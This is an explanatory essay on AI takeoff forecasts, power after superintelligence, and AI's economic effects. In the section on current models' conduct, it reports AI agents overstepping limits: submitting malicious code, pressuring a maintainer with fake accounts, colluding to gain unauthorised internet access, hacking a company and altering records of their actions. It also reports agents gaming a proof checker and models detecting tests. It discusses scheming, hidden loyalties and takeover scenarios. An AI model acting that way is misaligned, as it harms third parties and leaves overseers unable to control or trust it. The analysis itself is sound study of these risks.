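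The predictions about **politics** were the least accurate. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for chips by mid-2026. The forecasters saw no sign of this, although they were about right that Chinese models would trail by roughly six months. They consider their biggest error to be about public attention to AI. The poll they used to measure it showed no increase, though they suspect a different poll would have.

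All these grades cover the period before the story's takeoff. A reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of an enormous break after that. Accurate predictions in the first story are only modest evidence for the second.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys include the views of people who don't build takeoff models. The most detailed recent study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to independent researcher, but they disagreed about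 what would happen next and how soon. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were.

The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, finding some by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and others through personal contacts. They also defined an explosion for participants as exponential growth that no longer needs people, which sets no minimum speed.

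The largest survey avoids some of these problems but is now old. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The journal version, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes a strongly skewed sample less likely.

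Slightly more than half of those asked thought there was at least a roughly even chance that the following argument is correct: if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. On the long-term effects of superhuman AI, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of extremely good outcomes. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

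Wording affected the dates even more. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116, though the two should be nearly the same event. Even for tasks alone, respondents asked for the year matching a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. Many respondents probably had no settled forecast, and averaging their answers hides this.

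Survey results are easy to misread. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a newer panel of AI experts who answer repeated rounds of questions. The institute first reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked panel members to predict what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert who was certain that progress would not be rapid could still expect 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid". The institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed this out.

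### Forecasters have mostly been too slow

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts from several of these groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two passed $100 billion by July. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

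The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem. OpenAI published its models' solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR found that her January forecast for time horizons looked too cautious by early March.

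Forecasters were right, however, that AI would have little effect on total output and employment by now. Their record is therefore a reason to adjust forecasts of AI capabilities toward faster progress, but not necessarily forecasts of economic growth. It is also of little help in judging forecasts about the years after full automation, since nobody has yet been able to check any of those.

### The boldest forecasts of 2026

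Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that AI would do AI research without humans by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, long the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, said in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. In a podcast the same month, he said a takeover was possible within six to 12 months, according to thezvi. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. His short timelines are consistent with his earlier position, since he always expected a gradual takeoff to take only a few years.

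Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is less confident. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs, and in *My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, he gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks nobody knows how fast AI would improve itself once it had far more talent than compute, and that the process could fizzle out or accelerate sharply.

The boldest forecasters are a self-selected group, since people who expect an intelligence explosion are more likely to spend years modelling one. They also learn from one another. Mother Jones describes them as a small world in which, for example, Cotra and Christiano are married. Most of them follow METR's time horizons, and many changed their forecasts after the same METR report, whose main evidence Anthropic had redacted. A mistake in that evidence would affect many forecasts at once.

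The forecast dates also depend on what companies and governments do. The AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically possible, while its members campaign to slow it down. If they succeed, there could be no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 even if their model was right.

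## Who would hold power after superintelligence

AI systems might take power from people, or people might gradually lose influence without anyone seizing power. A small group might use AI to take over, or power might stay spread among many people and institutions. Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive don't predict who would control it. Takeoff speed matters most for outcomes that require one actor to get far ahead of all the others.

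### How a lead could become decisive

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for complete world domination. According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to one chapter of the book, Bostrom found that leaders in past technology races were usually a few months to a few years ahead. A rival that close behind would have similar abilities throughout a takeoff that lasted decades, but if takeoff lasted weeks, the leader could finish before anyone else started. Even if two projects overlapped, accelerating progress could leave the second far behind when the first reached superintelligence.

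Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage. The United States, for example, was the only country with atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949 and did not try to rule the world. One reader of the guide suggested that people would refuse a gamble with even odds of gaining world power or being destroyed, while an AI that didn't mind risk might accept it.

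Paul Christiano objected, in the same guide, that new technologies normally spread. Inventors usually gain more by selling a technology than by hoarding it, and a small group does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, so that its budget would do the work of $10 trillion. AI companies have since become much larger. A company that could spend $65 billion a year, which is what Anthropic was earning in September 2026, would need about a 150-fold increase in productivity to do the work of $10 trillion.

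Another reader replied that an AI would not have to outproduce the world economy if it could overpower the world's armies. Christiano thought a dominant company would be more likely to have its assets seized by governments than to get away with stealing theirs. But he agreed that a very fast jump in ability could be decisive if it surprised most of the world.

### Six months' lead at ten times the speed

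Suppose that two companies' software becomes three times as efficient every year, and that one company is six months ahead. AI then makes the leader's progress ten times as fast. The rival reaches the same point six months later and speeds up by the same amount. Until then, the leader makes ten months' worth of progress every month, measured at the old pace, and the rival makes one. The lead therefore grows by nine months' worth each month:

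6 + (9 × 6) = 60 months

| Months since the leader sped up | Lead, in progress at the old pace | Leader's software efficiency, compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 15 months | 3.9 times |
| 3 | 33 months | 21 times |
| 6 or more | 5 years | About 240 times |

The rival is never more than six months behind the leader. If progress kept accelerating, the efficiency gap between them would keep widening, but if the leader reached a limit, the rival would catch up within six months.

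It is unclear whether five years of progress would be enough for world domination. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that several times since the Industrial Revolution, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. For instance, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He concludes that even a continuous takeoff, 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, has at least a 30% chance of giving one project a decisive advantage.

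Kokotajlo equates a six-month lead in such a takeoff with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times makes six months equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would meet his 30-year standard only with a 60-fold speed-up, and with a tenfold speed-up the lead would have to be three years. His argument therefore holds for long leads or very fast takeoffs, but not for the case in the table.

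The calculation also leaves out theft. A rival that stole the leader's trained model could close most of the gap overnight. Kokotajlo doubts that spying would speed up as much as research, because people and institutions would work much as they do now. He points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. But the Soviet Union had to produce the material for its bomb, while a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model immediately. Rivals could also copy the leader by hiring its staff or training their own models on its outputs.

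Slow manufacturing would limit what the leader could do with its advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. But the coalition had already built its aircraft and missiles. A company with designs five years ahead of its rivals' would still need factories to build them, and those rivals would still have working nuclear weapons. The advantage would matter sooner in hacking, which needs no factories.

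### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

A takeover by AI doesn't necessarily require one project to get ahead. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain from power. He worries that they would seek power because it helps with almost any goal. His argument has six premises, and he estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

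| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
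| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%, the figure Carlsmith published in 2021. He raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. If the first two premises are now taken as true, his original numbers for the other four give about 10%. When he tried low and high estimates for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

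Such calculations can produce estimates that are too low or too high. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the final probability, and a catastrophe could also happen even if some premises are false. But Carlsmith acknowledges that he mostly discusses the subject with people who already worry about it, which may push his estimate up.

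None of the premises requires a fast takeoff or a single dominant AI. Many systems of similar ability could compete with one another and still leave people with no say. Carlsmith compares people in that situation to chimpanzees, who have little control over their future even though no single person or government rules the world.

A slower takeoff would help mainly by giving people more time to correct mistakes. Weaker systems might lie or try to escape in ways that people could still detect and stop. Carlsmith calls these incidents "warning shots" but doubts they would be enough. Punishing a model for lying might only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect. Governments can also fail to act on a warning for decades. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and the world has still not solved climate change. But countries have largely avoided human cloning, and Carlsmith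 thinks nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more certain. Kraus (2025) sets out their book's argument in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. They reason that training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to pursue goals, much as a chess program acts as if it wants to win. Developers can't choose those goals precisely, because training rewards behaviour rather than setting goals directly. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, yet many of us crave ice cream and junk food. A superintelligence could likewise behave well in training but pursue something strange once it had new options. They argue that it would have little use for people and would defeat them as easily as a modern army would defeat cavalry from 1825.

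*The Problem* (2025), a separate introduction from their institute, adds that most goals a superintelligence might have would be very bad for people, so our ignorance of its goals doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely. This is a fair objection to assuming even odds, but training does not pick goals at random from every possible goal. As Kraus points out, evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes. Animal breeding may therefore be a better comparison to training, since breeders have made dogs much friendlier than wolves. Nobody knows whether such methods would still work on a system that understood its trainers better than they understood it.

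Collier, in *More Was Possible*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a fast takeoff, although Yudkowsky denies this. Their book claims that humanity would get only one real attempt to align a superintelligence and so could not learn from its mistakes. But if each system were only slightly more capable than the last, researchers could test their methods many times. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that no test on an AI too weak to kill everyone can prove that a method will work on one that could.

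That answer shows why even gradual progress could be dangerous, but not why failure is nearly certain. Their level of confidence would require a reason to think that methods which worked on every weaker system would fail at that point. Such a reason could be a sharp jump in ability or an AI that deliberately behaved well until it could win.

Kraus also questions whether a misaligned AI would succeed. In the book's fictional example, an AI called Sable steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Its makers do almost no safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI even after years of plague. When the story begins, Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. In reality, AI helped prove it in November 2026, when governments and outside evaluators were already testing leading models for the kind of behaviour Sable hides.

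### What the conduct of current models can show

Some of those tests have produced what Carlsmith would call warning shots. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) examines a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. When they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

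Chan and colleagues describe a larger incident at OpenAI. About 1,200 AI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately, but they coordinated through an improvised message board and gained internet access without permission. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to alter the records of what they had done.

These cases show that a model will not reliably avoid harm just because it can recognise it. They are much weaker evidence that models seek lasting power, because in both cases the models were working on tasks that people had given them. In the UK test, the model also had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. People discovered what had happened, but they might not if a far more capable system tried something similar.

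Newer models have behaved better in some tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Anthropic rated its new model as low-risk for unsafe high-stakes behaviour. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This is good evidence that developers can greatly reduce one kind of misconduct within a few months.

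It is less clear how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. It also found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which gives people less to check. Anthropic's rating covers one model with today's abilities. A model can be low-risk because it has good goals or because it can't yet do much damage, and only good goals would still protect people from a superintelligence.

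### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI planning to take it. Christiano, who in November 2026 warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, described a slower failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). In that scenario, AI becomes very good at pursuing whatever people can measure. It might reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime, or increase people's wealth on paper without giving them more real control. As AI comes to run more of society, people find it harder to notice the difference between the measurements and what is really happening, or to do anything about it.

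In the second half of the essay, Christiano adds a more sudden ending. Training may produce some systems that seek influence because this helps them perform well. They cooperate while people can still stop them, until a war or other crisis causes many of them to fail at once. This could happen even if AI's abilities had grown gradually throughout.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why society might not correct a slow loss of human power. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because governments and companies depend on human work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work, most people would lose the income that lets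 them influence what the economy produces.

Competition would speed up this process. A company that required human approval for every decision would lose business to one that moved faster by letting AI decide. People would have less reason to learn skills that AI was about to take over, which would make them even easier to replace. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would depend less on its citizens. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying against laws that protected human jobs.

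People might not notice at first that they were losing power, because they could still be getting richer. Suppose the economy grew tenfold while people's share of all income fell from nearly 100% to 20%. They would have twice as much income as before but control only a fifth of spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until many can't afford to live.

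This argument depends on AI being able to replace people in nearly all work, but not on a sudden jump in ability. Slow adoption would delay the outcome but not prevent it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. For example, job losses might lead voters to demand restrictions on AI, or a fall in consumer spending might reduce investment in it.

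Another objection is that people would still have votes and property when their wages began to fall, and could use them to tax AI companies or give everyone a share in them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies and states would already be using AI to shape public opinion, and that any country that held back could fall behind its rivals. How much influence people kept would therefore depend heavily on whether they acted before they lost their economic power. The economic effects could also be very unequal. If AI systems faithfully obeyed their owners, power would pass to those owners rather than to the machines.

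### A few people seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the most extreme version of that outcome in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize a country normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that did their jobs could remove this protection. Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways it could happen:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally, even against the law.
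- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains a hidden loyalty into its models. If those models then help build their successors, the loyalty could spread to systems that the government or army later adopts.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people at the leading project keep its best AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

Exclusive access depends most on a fast takeoff, because the plotters need an AI much better than anyone else's. The two kinds of loyalty could develop over years, as the army and civil service automated their work. Chan and colleagues also warn that automating the main functions of a state would reduce the number of people whose consent a ruler needs.

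Solving alignment would not prevent such a coup and might even make it easier, because the plotters need an AI that does what they want. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore rejects the common view that everything depends on alignment. But the plotters would be taking a huge risk, because an AI powerful enough to overthrow a government might keep the power for itself, especially if the plotters had removed everyone else who could restrain it.

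Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outside experts check models for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most powerful systems. These safeguards would work best if governments introduced them before a takeoff, because a ruler who already had a loyal AI workforce could abolish them. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument relies on how coups work now and on what AI might soon be able to do.

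### Power stays divided

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, describes superintelligence as a growing collection of services and doubts that it has to be a single agent with its own aims. One service might design chips and another might test drugs, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. Others would improve the services themselves. People could then have superhuman help with any task while still choosing between the plans that AI proposed.

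This model allows for a very fast takeoff, since automated research could improve the services as quickly as it could improve a single agent. Its weakness, as Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), is that customers often want an AI that can pursue a goal by itself. Companies have since put agents to work on tasks lasting hours or days. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that developers would have no strong incentive to build AI that plans and understands power, largely because collections of specialised systems might be good enough. That possibility looks less likely now, although a company can still limit what each agent may do.

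Drexler also distinguishes what an AI can do in principle from what it can do against opposition. A system that could easily defeat the world of 2021 might fail against people who had strong AI of their own. Strong AI protects people only if at least some of those systems are on their side. Many misaligned systems could restrain one another without giving people any power, as in Carlsmith's comparison with chimpanzees.

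Chan and colleagues accept that rapid diffusion of AI could help preserve checks on power, and that progress in areas where defence has the advantage could make the world more stable. In cybersecurity, for example, AI can find and repair weaknesses as fast as it finds ways to attack them, but vaccines would still lag behind new diseases. Spreading AI widely would prevent a monopoly but also give dangerous abilities to more people. Protecting models from theft keeps them away from criminals but helps the leader stay ahead.

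*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and giving many parties access to the best models, so that keeping power divided doesn't depend on theft. This would let countries share AI's benefits without making every model public. These measures would help less if the best systems were working inside one company for months before anyone else could use them.

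Even if no one had a decisive lead, people might have too little time to use their power well. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 13 days. If events had moved ten times as fast, it would have lasted about 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who helped negotiate its end, believed the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within 24 hours. AI advisers could help people understand a crisis faster, but parliaments, courts and elections could not easily run ten times as fast unless people handed more of the decisions to AI.

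The AI Futures Project wants to gain that time by slowing takeoff. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the group called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, because it thinks people can postpone it but not prevent it. A delay would give researchers longer to work on alignment and governments longer to set up checks on power. But it would require the leading companies and countries to slow down together, since a project that continued in secret could gain the lead that the others had given up.

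## How far machine intelligence could go and what it would change

### Why AI might not stop at the human level

Slowing takeoff would give people more time but would not change how far machine intelligence can eventually go. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau near the human level, at least if many systems work together. They point out that digital minds have advantages over people, and that these advantages grow with computing power.

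Current language models can take in several books within seconds, and faster chips would also speed up their thinking. Developers can copy a trained system with everything it has learned, so they would need to train an expert AI chip designer only once. Copies can pool their experience directly, without having to put it into words as people do. Brains may still have some advantages. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation, and Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep abstract ideas partly because they communicate so slowly. Machines with fast connections might not need to form such ideas.

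Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence:

| Route | How it could go beyond the human level | What could slow or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers train larger models and run more copies | Good data, money, chips or energy run short |
| New paradigms | Researchers invent systems that keep learning or need far less data | Nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come |
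| Collectives | Many human-level AIs divide up the work, as a company or a market does | Coordination is costly, and errors spread |
| Recursive improvement | AI improves its own code, training data and organisation | Research gets harder, and nobody can reliably grade superhuman work |

Developers can follow all four at once, and governments could deliberately slow any of them.

Collectives could matter most if individual systems stopped improving at the human level, because falling costs would still let companies run millions of them. But a large group does not always outperform a more talented individual. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how Garry Kasparov won a chess game in 1999 against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move with advice from four world-class players. AI systems could organise themselves much better than those voters did, but nobody knows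 for which tasks this would be enough to outperform greater individual talent.

Grading is a problem both for groups of AI agents and for AI that improves itself. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. An AI that used a faulty test to guide its own improvement could likewise get better only at that test.

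The most fundamental doubt is whether models trained on human writing can form new concepts. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a current model trained only on science from before Newton could arrive at general relativity. They argue that AI's achievements so far, such as new theorems and protein structures, came mostly from exploring concepts that people had already defined. If so, AI might have to learn new concepts from experiments, and only as fast as those experiments can be run.

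### The theoretical ideal

Universal AI, a mathematical ideal, is at the far end of the scale. Its standard form is AIXI, an agent defined by Marcus Hutter, one of Genewein's co-authors. AIXI starts by considering every world that a computer program could generate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a world whose program is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI updates these weights as it observes the world, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

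Hutter and Shane Legg used the same idea to define a score for any agent's intelligence:

intelligence = sum over all computable worlds of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Here *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for a world, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there. By definition, no agent scores higher than AIXI.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* for every world. Approximations improve with more computing power, but the simplest ones need rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. The score also averages over a vast number of worlds unlike ours. It shows that intelligence can have a precise meaning far above the human level, but it doesn't show how much better than people a machine we could build would be at medicine or engineering.

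Perfect reasoning would not remove the need for evidence. AIXI makes the fewest prediction errors possible on average, but it still makes some because it has to learn from experience.

### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

Some limits come from physics. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so to a mind that thought a thousand times as fast as a person, a message sent that far would seem to take more than a minute. Heat also limits industry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. People now use about 0.01% as much energy as that sunlight provides. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would reach half the sunlight's level in about 32 years, so growth that fast would soon have to slow, become far more efficient or move into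 space.

Chaos limits how far ahead systems such as the weather can be predicted. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Making the initial measurements a thousand times as precise would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, and making them a million times as precise would extend it by about 40. A superintelligence could make better use of the measurements, but its forecast errors would still double every two days.

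Other problems take too much computation. No computer could search every possible chess game to prove its play was perfect, yet chess programs easily beat every human, because approximations are often good enough. Genewein and colleagues therefore think little can be inferred from such limits about what a superintelligence could do in practice.

Assumed limits can also be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all be true together. It implied that each additional variable would multiply the work in the hardest cases by at least some fixed factor. AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method that requires work that grows more slowly than the hypothesis allowed, and a Claude model found the core of that method. OpenAI's separate refutation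 came with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported.

The refutation doesn't make such problems easy. If the number of steps grew as 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*), for example, a problem with 1,000 variables could still take about 51,000 years on a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second. But the refutation does show that a widely believed conjecture may not be a real limit. No intelligence can get round a proved result, such as Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

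The time experiments take may be the most important limit in the near term. A machine can think about a drug for the equivalent of a thousand years, but it still has to wait for trial results, unless it can simulate the body accurately enough.

### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in the decade after it matches human researchers. If the century after 1925 had gone that fast, people would have walked on the moon by mid-1929, and the first atomic test would have come only about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. People would still have thought at their normal speed, which the paper compares to living through the century at its normal pace but being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

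Their calculation uses Jones's law, with a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the whole economy. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, so technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25%, a year. To make it improve ten times as fast for a decade:

1. Research effort has to jump 21.5-fold at once, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10.
2. It then has to grow by 40% a year, instead of 4%, to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find.

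21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

Without the initial jump, effort would have to double roughly every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much faster growth. They estimate that the research effort AI can supply is growing at least 25-fold a year, because each year running a model of a given ability gets ten times cheaper and the compute available for running models grows 2.5-fold. In their cautious scenario, training runs stop growing and there is no software explosion, but AI's research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. In their model, this growth produces more than 300 years of progress.

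The main objection is that experiments and construction limit the speed of progress, however much thinking AI can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by giving thinking a 70% weight in research and holding physical inputs fixed. Thinking then has to grow about 7,400-fold instead of 620-fold, which is still far less than ten-million-fold.

That version assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.83 instead of 1, with the same weights, even unlimited thinking raises research effort only about 410-fold, less than the 620-fold needed for a century of progress in a decade. At 0.5, the limit is little more than threefold. The forecast therefore depends much more on how well thinking can replace equipment than on how many AI researchers there are.

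Waiting for experiments could have a similar effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Philip Trammell with a model in which progress depends on the logarithm of research effort, because many experiments have to be done in sequence. If effort grows steadily by a factor of ten million over a decade, technology growth rises from 1.5% a year to almost 20% by the end of the decade. The average is about 10.6%, which gives roughly 70 years of progress in ten. The model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would lower the estimate further.

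MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress could come mainly from fields that need few experiments. AI could also reuse old data, run simulations and plan each experiment very carefully, while people and later robots built more laboratories. These are good reasons to expect very fast progress in mathematics and computer science. But a fast-improving field can shrink as a share of the economy, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge. A century of new mathematics also would not show whether a drug was safe. Progress is therefore more likely to be very uneven than to amount to a century's worth in every field.

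Even uneven progress would force people to make difficult decisions quickly. Besides AI takeover and the concentration of power, MacAskill and Moorhouse list:

- new weapons, such as engineered diseases and insect-sized armed drones, one for every person on Earth, that could fit in a large aircraft hangar
- AI that is extremely good at persuasion, or people who distrust all arguments because of it
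- regimes that use loyal AI to keep their values in force indefinitely
- digital minds that may deserve rights, although giving each copy a vote would favour whichever copied itself fastest
- a race for resources in space, where an early lead could become permanent

They doubt that people can leave all of this to a future superintelligence. Some dangers would arrive before it did, and some opportunities would be gone by then. For example, rivals may find it easier to agree to share power before they know who will win.

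### When wages rise and when they collapse

Faster progress would not necessarily raise wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as a large set of tasks and assumes that AI first takes over those that need the least computation. Automation crowds people into fewer tasks, which lowers wages. But it also encourages investment in machines, and having more machines makes the remaining human work more valuable. Wages rise or fall depending on which effect is stronger.

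If *K* is the amount of capital, *L* the amount of labour and *b* the share of tasks that machines can do, human work stays scarce as long as:

*K*/*b* > *L*/(1 − *b*)

Korinek and Suh's simulation starts with a *K* of 4.6 and an *L* of 1. If capital didn't grow, the condition would fail once machines could do 82% of tasks. There would then be too little human-only work to employ everyone, so some people would have to compete with machines, and all wages would fall to what a machine earns. With twice as much capital, this would not happen until machines could do 90% of tasks.

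| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

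In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18% a year, so a collapse in wages can accompany an enormous boom.

If some tasks always remain for people, faster automation can help workers up to a point. With the simulation's settings, long-run wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18% a year, people cannot build capital quickly enough to keep human work scarce, and wages collapse. In a version with scarce natural resources, where land and minerals receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

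Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, are less certain that wages would collapse. They find that full automation would almost certainly push labour's share of income towards zero, but a tiny share of a huge economy can still provide good wages. If output grew 100-fold while labour's share fell from 60% to 1%, total wages would rise by two thirds. If the share fell to 0.1%, they would drop to a sixth of their old level. They also point out that the low final wage in Korinek and Suh's simulation depends on how productive people would be beside machines, which can't be determined from past data.

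People would keep some jobs because customers want a human. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek suggests these would include childcare, therapy, sport, the arts and religion, as well as deciding which values AI should follow. Other jobs might last only until the law changed or customers came to trust machines. He argues that people would not be safe just because they always had a comparative advantage, meaning something they are relatively better at. Horses still had one after the combustion engine arrived, but the engine greatly reduced their economic value.

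### Why ownership would matter

Once wages fell to almost nothing, most income would go to the owners of machines, land and other scarce resources. People with shares or property could become very rich, while those who had only their work to sell could lose nearly all their income. Ownership is already much more unequal than income, and few people without property could then earn enough to buy any.

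Korinek points out that the same growth would make it cheap to compensate workers. In his simulation with Suh, wages start at 66% of output. If output then grew by 18% a year and wages vanished, replacing the lost income would take about 13% of output after 10 years and 2.4% after 20. The difficulty would be political, because the people who needed the money would no longer have the bargaining power that comes from work.

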